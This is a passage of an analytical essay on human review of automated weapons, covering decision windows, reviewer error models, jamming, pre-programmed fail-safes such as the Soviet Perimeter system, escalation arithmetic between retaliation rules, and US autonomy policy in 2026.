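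Because so many outputs go unread, making reviewers more accurate barely reduces the total. Reducing *h* from 0.1 to zero lowers it only from 0.0082 to 0.008, while halving the unread share to 40 per cent lowers it to 0.0046. But the same staff would then have to read three times as many outputs in the same hours, and would probably miss a larger share of the errors. If *h* rose to 0.5, the total would be 0.007, and two-thirds of the improvement would be lost.

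The West Point figures give a rough idea of *h*. If reviewers read everything, about 0.8 wrong outputs in a thousand get through at the cadets' miss rate of 8.3 per cent, and 1.8 at the public's rate of 18.2 per cent. That difference of one in a thousand is much smaller than the seven in a thousand added by leaving 80 per cent unread. An average also doesn't show which errors nearly every reviewer would miss. For a friendly aircraft that matches the missile criteria and does not answer an IFF challenge, *h* may be close to one.

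Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. Suppose they reject 5 per cent of these and, as before, catch 90 per cent of wrong ones. Of every thousand outputs, they stop nine of the ten that are wrong and about fifty of the 990 that are right, or about five and a half correct outputs for every wrong one. If reviewers wrongly reject a name on a list, someone may only have to look at the file again, but people on the base may die if they reject a correct warning of an incoming rocket.

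For example, the crew of the USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet in May 1987, did not treat it as a threat, and never fired at it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

The West Point experiment is little help in estimating how often reviewers do this. It reports "algorithm aversion" of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, but the measure counts people who kept their answer after receiving correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include those whose answer was already correct.

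Sometimes the best policy is to keep people from intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots not to touch the controls during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. She argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". Although Hawley criticizes Patriot, he accepts that a crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation, and that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed.

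### What an effective review needs

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to find out. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for urgent defence. It says that people cannot build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that more time keeps helping noticeably until about seven. Its evidence comes partly from a laboratory study of drivers, which may not apply well to air defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a target is plainly wrong, but it would not be enough to find out why an aircraft has not answered. Rogers had more than three minutes and still misidentified the aircraft he was assessing.

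Time for review is useful only if the reviewer can get independent evidence, as the NORAD officers did. People who all expect an enemy are not fully independent of one another. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers.

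A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse and must know which action counts as a refusal. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force had to approve every Patriot engagement, even in self-defence, so people outside the battery made the decision. This made the system nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get permission. Hawley thinks it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them.

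All of these arrangements can fail if reviewers have too much to check. Using the Maven Smart System, software that helps find targets in sensor data, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 war. If those twenty also have to check as many targets as the larger cell did, each person has about a hundred times as many to check.

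Finally, reviewers watch what happens to colleagues who wait. The Navy relieved the Stark's captain of command and reprimanded him. After the Vincennes, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe announced that nobody would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A memorandum at the front of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) also withdrew an administrative censure. The Stark's crew had failed to ready their defences, which is different from pausing to check, but any captain in the Gulf could see that only the Stark's mistake had ended a career. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board did recommend reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the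 crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

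## How speed takes the human out of the decision

Better training and clearer authority help a reviewer only if there is time to use them. Faster weapons and weapons that stay hidden longer both shorten the decision window, which opens when the warning arrives rather than at launch. Verification time is harder to cut. A computer can combine data from several sensors almost at once, but a radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, a pilot takes a while to answer a radio call, and somebody has to read the result and think about it. If the window is shorter than the verification time, the reviewer has to decide before the evidence arrives.

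### Seconds, minutes and hours

A warship defending itself has the least time to decide. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar twenty metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying five metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile then reaches the ship in about a minute and a half, and one three times as fast takes about half a minute. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach the missile. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper commanded American naval forces in the Middle East when the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, were attacking ships in the Red Sea. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that crews had between nine and fifteen seconds to decide whether to shoot.

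Aegis has an automatic mode for such attacks. The crew sets rules in advance for the speed, height, heading and identification of a threat, then turns a key that allows the ship to launch. The ship then fires at any track that meets the rules unless somebody stops it. Phalanx, a ship's last line of defence, combines a radar, a computer and the same kind of Gatling gun as C-RAM. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that, according to CNN, had come within a mile. At that distance a cruise missile is five or six seconds from impact, so the gun is useful only if somebody has already set it to fire by itself.

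Phalanx has no IFF equipment and selects targets by how they move. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, as an Iraqi missile approached. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri.

A president warned of a nuclear attack has only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing missiles based on sensor data before enemy warheads can destroy them in their silos. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, but other steps take up most of that time. Satellites must detect the launch, officers must assess it, and someone must find the president and explain what is happening. Any order to fire must then reach the launch crews in time for their missiles to leave the silos. Ronald Reagan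 complained in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), that this left him six minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time, as Carter's advisers found in 1980.

This deadline is partly a matter of policy. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre pointed out that the United States and Russia have both built forces meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. He added that a large first strike could still leave the victim at a severe disadvantage, which gives leaders a reason to launch early. A president determined to save the missiles in silos has about six minutes to decide, but one who relies on submarines at sea can wait to see whether a warhead explodes, at the risk of losing those missiles.

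Ground strikes usually leave far more time for a decision than a naval gunner has. American air planners normally take about 72 hours from choosing a target to attacking it, but they have less time when the target may move. On 7 April 2003 an American bomber hit a house in the Mansour district of Baghdad where an informant had placed Saddam Hussein. American officials said at the time that about 45 minutes passed between the tip and the bombs. Saddam survived, and Human Rights Watch estimated in *Off Target* (2003) that the strike killed eighteen civilians. The time needed depends on what has to be decided, and 45 minutes was too short to establish who was in a house in an enemy capital.

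### From approving to setting limits

In the earlier mortar example, the operator had fifteen seconds and needed ten to check for friendly aircraft, so they could approve each shot. Suppose a faster round leaves only five seconds. If the weapon still waits for approval, it fires too late and the round hits the base. The commander therefore has a strong reason to let the weapon fire by default and give the operator a veto. The operator may still notice a track that starts at the base's own runway, but cannot finish the check. With only one second, the operator cannot react at all. People then control the weapon only through choices made beforehand about which targets it may attack, where, and for how long.

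American officers have described the move from approval to veto as a goal. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of NORAD, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. He said this would let them decide at "the speed of relevance" while keeping people for the choices that ethically required them. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

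In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that a human is always in the loop, even at high speed, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He thinks a commander who has planned an attack properly with trained staff has already exercised the necessary judgement. He therefore wants rules for the planning stage, including certified planners and a checklist of restrictions.

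This is a good argument that commanders should not escape responsibility just because the weapon chose the moment to fire. It is weaker as an account of a fail-safe, because a person who sets limits in advance cannot use anything learned afterwards. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Somebody approved an attack on that formation, but it is uncertain whether the approval covers a search for single tanks that might once have belonged to it.

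### A model of unresolved alarms

A simple model shows how sharply the risk can rise as the window closes. Suppose that the time needed to recognise a false alarm varies at random, with an average of *v* minutes, and follows an exponential distribution. This means that an alarm still unresolved after five minutes is as likely to be settled in the next minute as one that has just begun. If the decision window lasts *T* minutes, the share of false alarms still unresolved when it closes is

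*e*^(−*T*/*v*).

The table uses invented values of ten false alarms a year and an average verification time of two minutes. The last column keeps the same overall average but assumes that nine in ten alarms take an average of one minute to verify, while one in ten is much harder and takes an average of eleven.

| Decision window | Share unresolved | Unresolved a year | Unresolved a year if one in ten is hard |
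|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 4 minutes | 13.5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 minute | 60.7% | 6.1 | 4.2 |

With a ten-minute window, about one alarm every fifteen years takes longer to resolve than the window allows. With four minutes, one or two a year do, and with one minute, most do. The risk depends only on the ratio of the window, *T*, to the verification time, *v*, so a side that loses half its window can keep the risk constant by verifying twice as fast. This is one argument for automating more of nuclear warning. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there was a legitimate argument for using AI to detect an attack earlier and make the information more reliable, which would give the person who decides more time. The same software could leave that person worse off if it produced more false alarms.

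The hard alarms in the last column make a long window much less safe than the simple formula suggests. Real warnings probably resemble this column more closely, because most have a familiar cause and a few, like the exercise data of 1979, do not. The formula also overstates the safety of short windows. It assumes some alarms can be resolved within seconds, but Petrov's radars could not have provided any information for many minutes, however well their crews worked.

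The table is only an illustration, and an unresolved alarm does not always lead to a launch. Leaders may wait, and would be wise to when the warning shows five missiles. The rate of mistaken launches is the rate of unresolved alarms multiplied by *q*, the probability that a leader launches without knowing whether the alarm is true. If *q* is one in a thousand, 1.4 unresolved alarms a year produce a mistaken launch about once in 700 years. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, but it is surely higher in a crisis than on a quiet night. It would be one if a government gave the decision to a machine programmed to launch on any alarm still unresolved.

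*Accidental Nuclear War: A Risk Assessment* (1986), by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott, assesses risk using how often false alarms happen, how long they take to resolve, and how long a side can wait before it must launch. It uses the American record of false alarms and is mainly concerned with a crisis in which a country has adopted launch on warning. Shrinking decision time was a practical worry because the United States had recently stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within about ten minutes' flight of targets in the western Soviet Union. A model of this kind can give a probability of war only if someone assumes how leaders treat an alarm they cannot resolve, and that assumption has the least evidence behind it.

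Sennott also studied overlapping alarms. If there were ten alarms a year, each lasting two minutes, one would begin during another about once in 2,600 years. At ten a day, this would happen about once a week. That rate is conceivable for minor signals, since the 3,700 conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted average almost seven a day. Two faults that occur together can look like two sensors confirming each other, and during a crisis, forces on both sides do more of the things that trigger sensors.

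### Why rivals automate anyway

Rivalry discourages governments from slowing down, even though a short decision window is dangerous. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that AI can shrink the time for observing and interpreting events to almost nothing, but that the decision cycle still runs at human speed while a person has to decide. An enemy who removes that person gets a faster cycle. Scharre recalled Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions are bad but faster.

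Game theory describes the problem with a table of payoffs. Suppose two rivals, countries A and B, each choose whether to keep a human check. Being the only fast side adds 2 to a country's payoff, being the only slow side subtracts 3, and automating subtracts 1 for accidents. These numbers are again invented. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the check | B automates |
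|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A automates** | 1, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps its check, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by keeping its own. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating and −3 by keeping its check. A does better by automating in either case, and so does B. Both end up with −1, though each would have got 0 if both had kept their checks. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

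The outcome depends heavily on how much harm accidents do. If that harm rises from 1 to 2.5, automating alone brings −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. But a country whose rival has automated still does better by following (−2.5) than by holding out (−3). Each side would now keep its check if it were confident that the other would too. If the harm is 4, each side does better not to automate, whatever the other does. Work's question rests on the assumption that bad decisions do less harm than slow ones. That may be true of intercepting missiles but not of attacking cities, so no single table covers all of war.

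A rival can't easily be confident that a human will check each decision, because that check can be a matter of procedure. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final call on each target. A rival who photographed or even captured an Altius could not be sure that the Americans would use the next one that way, and might prepare for faster attacks that don't wait for an operator's approval.

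The best evidence of an actual race in speed comes from computer security. The Cipher Brief article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A company that takes a few days to have a person review each repair is now often too late. The delay from human review does real harm here, but a mistaken computer repair is also much easier to undo than the mistaken sinking of a ship.

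### What still moves slowly

One objection is that wars still depend on people and equipment that take time to move. A destroyer at thirty knots covers about 55 kilometres in an hour. Troops need food and fuel, captured ground needs somebody to hold it, and even an intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive. An algorithm that plans an invasion in three seconds saves a staff several weeks of work, but the landing ships still take days to cross the sea. During those days people can check the plan, talk to the other government or call the ships back.

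The reply is right about most of what armed forces do. Machine speed is decisive where sensing, deciding and acting happen quickly, as in missile defence, jamming, cyberattacks and perhaps fights between swarms of drones. Elsewhere, a few extra minutes of review may do very little harm. Scharre himself expects fighting at machine speed along an entire front to be several decades away, if it comes. Ramos makes a similar distinction for a different reason. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse them, but not in close ground combat among civilians.

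Slow movement gives less protection when it brings fast weapons within range of each other. Two fleets may take a week to reach a strait and then have ninety seconds to react to a missile. Their governments can use the week to decide whether the fleets should go, but the captain who sees the missile still has only ninety seconds. If the two fleets exchange fire automatically, sailors may die before the governments can make another decision, even if that takes only minutes.

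Some haste is also unnecessary, as it was with the Chinese ship in 2026. Unlike a crew with a missile a mile away, commanders who set their own deadline can restore a human check by waiting.

### Jamming removes the person in another way

In Ukraine, people have often lost control of drones because of radio jamming rather than slow reactions. Both armies jam the link between a drone and its pilot. A small propeller-driven drone may fly for many minutes, long enough for somebody to look at the target and change their mind, but jamming keeps the picture from reaching the pilot and the order to stop from reaching the drone. The drone's builders have to decide whether it should then abort or continue the attack. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, so there is strong pressure to let it continue.

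Designers have given operators different amounts of control over drone attacks. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could continue and pick out its target if it lost the signal. Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly needs no operator to find, choose and attack a target.

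*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases in which autonomous weapons killed people. In 2024, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said AI had identified the targets within an area that people had selected. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, and a forensic analysis showed that it had no link to a human operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. An operator with a working camera might have steered it away, or might have hit the station anyway and killed the same people.

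Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wants a treaty on these weapons, says the Bakhmut attack was probably the first of its kind, but this is uncertain. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link, although the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. An outsider who finds the wreckage often cannot tell whether a person chose the target before the link failed.

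Speed and jamming call for different remedies. Since 2024 both armies in Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. A jammer cannot affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A cable would not help a sailor who has five seconds to judge a missile. Confusing the two problems makes it easy to defend an autonomous drone by citing the speed of modern war when the drone needs a better link.

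### American policy in late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued on 25 January 2023. As quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, it requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a human in the loop or set a minimum time for review. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. A ship's automatic defences can therefore satisfy it. Deveraux finds the directive strict about developing an autonomous weapon, since senior officials must approve it and testers must try it against an adaptive opponent, but finds little guidance on how commanders should use one afterwards.

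The rule for nuclear weapons is firmer. DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that bars federal agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. Even with this rule, the person kept in place would have no more than six minutes to decide.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell around September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

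Other documents from 2026 put more weight on speed. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the strategy lists seven projects with short deadlines, including Swarm Forge and Agent Network. The targeting doctrine revised in April goes further. NDTV quotes a passage saying that the speed of future warfare, along with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true, because the passage is about what future warfare may require and the Pentagon was describing its current AI.

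On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They plan to ask Congress for new powers, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

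The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company, tested whether a supplier could impose a stricter limit. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused in February, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk and the Pentagon ordered its removal. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges ruled on a procurement law and did not decide how much human judgement a weapon needs.

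The Pentagon does not always follow its own AI guidance, according to a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that most teams had at least begun to apply the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

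## Pre-programmed rules as fail-safes

If a weapon has to fire before anyone can judge its target, the only restraints left are the ones people built in beforehand. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) already requires an autonomous weapon to complete each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more operator input before continuing. When a missile is seconds away, nobody can give that input, so in practice the weapon has to break off.

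A computer can apply a pre-programmed rule in a fraction of a second, so the rule can work even when there is almost no time to decide. Whether it stops the right attacks depends on what triggers it and how easily an accident or an enemy can defeat it.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Navigation data puts the weapon or target outside a boundary | Blocks the attack | False navigation signals; civilians inside the boundary |
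| Time limit | A clock runs out | Disarms or destroys the weapon | A change in the area before then |
| Ammunition limit | The number of shots reaches a maximum | Ends the firing | Decoys; the same fault in many weapons |
| Target-type limit | Sensor data does not match an approved type | Blocks the shot | Misidentification; civilian objects of the approved type |
| Lost-contact rule | The link to the operator fails | Holds fire or sends the weapon home | Jamming; a forged signal |
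| Proportional return fire | Incoming fire | Caps the reply at a multiple of the force received | Overestimated damage; a rival with a higher multiple |
| Automatic pause | Shots or losses pass a set rate | Stops the weapon until a person restarts it | A real attack during the pause |

### Limits built into the weapon

Time limits are older than computers. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines allowed navies to lay floating contact mines only if these became harmless within an hour of leaving their control. A time limit does not depend on identifying a target, so an enemy cannot defeat it with a disguise. But it does not protect a fishing boat that hits the mine before the hour is up.

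An area limit is only as reliable as the weapon's navigation. In June 2017, satellite-navigation receivers on ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport on land, probably because somebody was transmitting false signals. A drone receiving such signals could be miles outside its permitted area while its software calculated that it was inside.

It is hard to trick a weapon into exceeding an ammunition limit, but the limit allows every wrong shot up to the maximum. With a very low limit, the weapon runs out of ammunition sooner in a real attack.

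Rules about target type come closest to the judgement a person would make, but they depend on the sensors and software most likely to be wrong, as in the Tornado shootdown. Warship guns have a much cruder safeguard that avoids this problem, a cut-out that breaks the firing circuit when the barrel points at the ship's own structure, whatever the radar shows. It works because the structure never moves relative to the gun, so a fixed cut-out on the Jarrett could not have protected the Missouri, a separate ship under way.

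### When contact is lost

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version no longer states this rule, although it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

A rule to hold fire invites jamming, and it also does not specify when the weapon may fire again. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, asks what evidence a system should need before it regains a permission it correctly lost, and warns that an enemy can manipulate this recovery too.

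Suppose a drone loses satellite navigation and its software withdraws permission to attack. A minute later the drone picks up a clear signal, which could come from the satellites or from an enemy transmitter. A cautious designer would make permission harder to regain than to lose, perhaps by requiring the satellite position to match the camera's view of the ground for several minutes. The drone is of little use during those minutes, and a commander who misses enough chances to attack may order the rule switched off.

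### Bombers that turned back

Nuclear forces have treated the absence of an order both as a signal to call off an attack and as a signal to launch one. In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it wanted them in the air at the first warning, even an uncertain one. In 1958 it adopted a procedure called Fail Safe, later renamed positive control. Crews flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. The bombers would therefore return if a radio broke or headquarters made no decision.

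The rule gave people more time for judgement, because a commander could protect the bombers within minutes and put off the decision to attack for an hour or more. Commanders could not delay the decision in this way with missiles, because nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.

The procedure had several weaknesses. Soviet jamming might have blocked the attack order and turned back a genuine retaliation, and bombers that returned to refuel were again easy targets. The Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council in April 1958 about American bombers flying towards its borders. Radar could not show whether a bomber would turn back. The procedure also kept bombers from attacking if no order arrived, but it did not protect against a false order. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault sends American bombers the order to attack.

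Locks on warheads also make inaction the default. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. The lock, called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from exploding until somebody enters the right code. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. These locks stop a thief or a disobedient officer, but not a mistaken order from the people who hold the codes.

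Those people included the military as well as presidents. Bruce Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian military establishments each had custody of all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. Blair, a former missile launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the organisation responsible for the locks had made them useless as a safeguard.

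### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leadership. As Blair describes it, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, first activated a special radio station by sending it a message that contained part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. Equipment at the station then monitored communications with the General Staff and checked for nuclear explosions nearby. If the equipment lost contact and detected explosions, it composed a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, broadcasting the order, and the missiles would fire without any action by their crews.

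Soviet forces tested part of this system on 13 November 1984. A rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The system entered service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which relies on a 2009 Wired article by Nicholas Thompson. Thompson had interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces.

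The Wired account, quoted in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, adds that if signs of a nuclear explosion appeared but the link to the General Staff survived, the system shut itself off after some 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the sensors measured ground tremors, light and air pressure.

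Accounts differ on how many people were in the bunker and what they did. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Beudot mentions three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Wired, describes a single man with a launch button. Their number matters less than whether they were free to refuse, because only then would they have been humans in the loop rather than part of the machinery. Even then, they would have had very little information to judge by, because they received authority only after losing the link they would have used to check what had happened.

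Perimeter would not have reacted to Petrov's alarm, because sunlight reflecting off clouds produces no seismic signal. Requiring both nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff was also safer than acting on either one alone. But the two conditions were not fully independent, because a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could have set off the sensors and cut the lines to the General Staff at the same moment. Someone also had to switch the system on, and would have been most likely to do so in a crisis.

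Yarynich and another Soviet source argued that Perimeter was meant to keep leaders from launching too early, according to Wired text in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who trusts that retaliation is certain has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. In ABC News' 2009 *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action*, Thompson said the system was still in place but on lower alert.

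The United States gave similar authority to officers instead of equipment. Blair wrote that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The conditions for this pre-delegation were much like Perimeter's, but a commander could still decide that the signs were misleading.

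### Two rules that answer each other

A rule that looks restrained by itself can still escalate a fight, depending on how the other side responds. Suppose country A answers each attack with *a* times the force it received, and country B answers with *b* times. If B opens with force *F*, A replies with *aF* and B responds with *abF*. Each round therefore multiplies the violence by *ab*, and after *n* rounds it reaches

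*F*(*ab*)^*n*.

The exchange grows if *ab* is above one and fades if it is below one. The table shows some invented values.

| Rules | Multiplier per round | Force after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.1 | 1.32 | 16 times the start |
| *a* = *b* = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 times the start |
| *a* = *b* = 0.9, and one side overestimates the damage by 30% | 1.05 | 1.7 times the start |
| *a* = *b* = 0.9, and both overestimate it by 30% | 1.37 | 23 times the start |

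In the last row, both governments have chosen to answer with less than they received, but the violence still grows faster than in the first row. Each overestimates the damage by 30 per cent and replies with 90 per cent of its estimate, so each reply does 1.17 times the damage of the attack before it. At the same reply rate, an overestimate of 12 per cent by both sides is enough to make the exchange grow. Errors of this size are easy to imagine, since a crew under fire does not know exactly what hit it or what the attacker was aiming at.

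Missiles also come in whole numbers, so a ship hit by one missile cannot fire nine-tenths of a missile back. If its software and the enemy's both round up to one, the two sides will keep trading single missiles until one side runs out.

Delaying each reply doesn't change the multiplier, but it gives the two governments time to talk. If each side takes ten seconds to reply, ten rounds last a little over three minutes. With a ten-minute wait before each reply, they last more than three hours. Limiting the force of any reply also helps, because the exchange stops growing once it reaches that limit, though it may continue at that level.

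This arithmetic drove up the prices of two Amazon booksellers in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how his laboratory looked for an out-of-print textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, and found two new copies priced at more than a million dollars each. Once a day, the seller profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

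One seller's rule always set its price below the other's, yet the two rules together raised prices by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to pass $23 million. Prices peaked on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath then noticed and lowered its price. Its copy fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

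In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) cite this episode as evidence that algorithms already push each other into runaway behaviour. It is good evidence that two simple rules can have an effect neither owner wanted, but little evidence of how often weapons would do the same. The sellers also had no need to react quickly, because nobody had to buy the book. As Eisen noted, neither program had a sanity check on its prices, and a maximum of a few hundred dollars would have been enough.

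Because bordeebook's price depended on profnath's, one seller could bring both prices down. Similarly, A could end the exchange by not replying, if B's weapons only retaliated in strict proportion to A's attacks. But A would have to leave B's last strike unanswered and trust that B's weapons really followed that rule.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping keeps a train safe on an empty track, but it endangers a warship that is firing at an approaching missile. The Department of Defense recognises this in its directive, which says that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

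A short calculation shows how much the right default depends on the situation. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is really attacking. If the ship holds fire against a real attack, *L* people die, and if it fires at something harmless, *W* people die. Holding fire costs an average of *pL* lives, while firing costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding fire is therefore better when

*p* < *W* / (*W* + *L*).

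Suppose a hit on the ship would kill 200 sailors and firing would certainly prevent it. If the object might be a friendly aircraft with two people aboard, holding fire saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack is below about 1 per cent. If it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, as in the Vincennes case, the figure rises to 59 per cent. No single fixed threshold is right for both cases. Programmers could write a separate rule for each, but the software would have to identify a possible airliner correctly, which the Vincennes's crew failed to do.

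The right default for nuclear forces also varies between countries. If the rule is not to launch until warheads have exploded, a government with submarines at sea can still retaliate, but one with only vulnerable missiles might lose most of its force.

### What an enemy can do with a known rule

An attacker who knows that a gun pauses after twenty shots can send twenty cheap drones and follow them with a missile. If the gun ignores anything slower than a set speed, the attacker can fly slower than that. Similarly, Eisen and his colleagues could predict the booksellers' prices to several digits and began imagining ways to profit from it.

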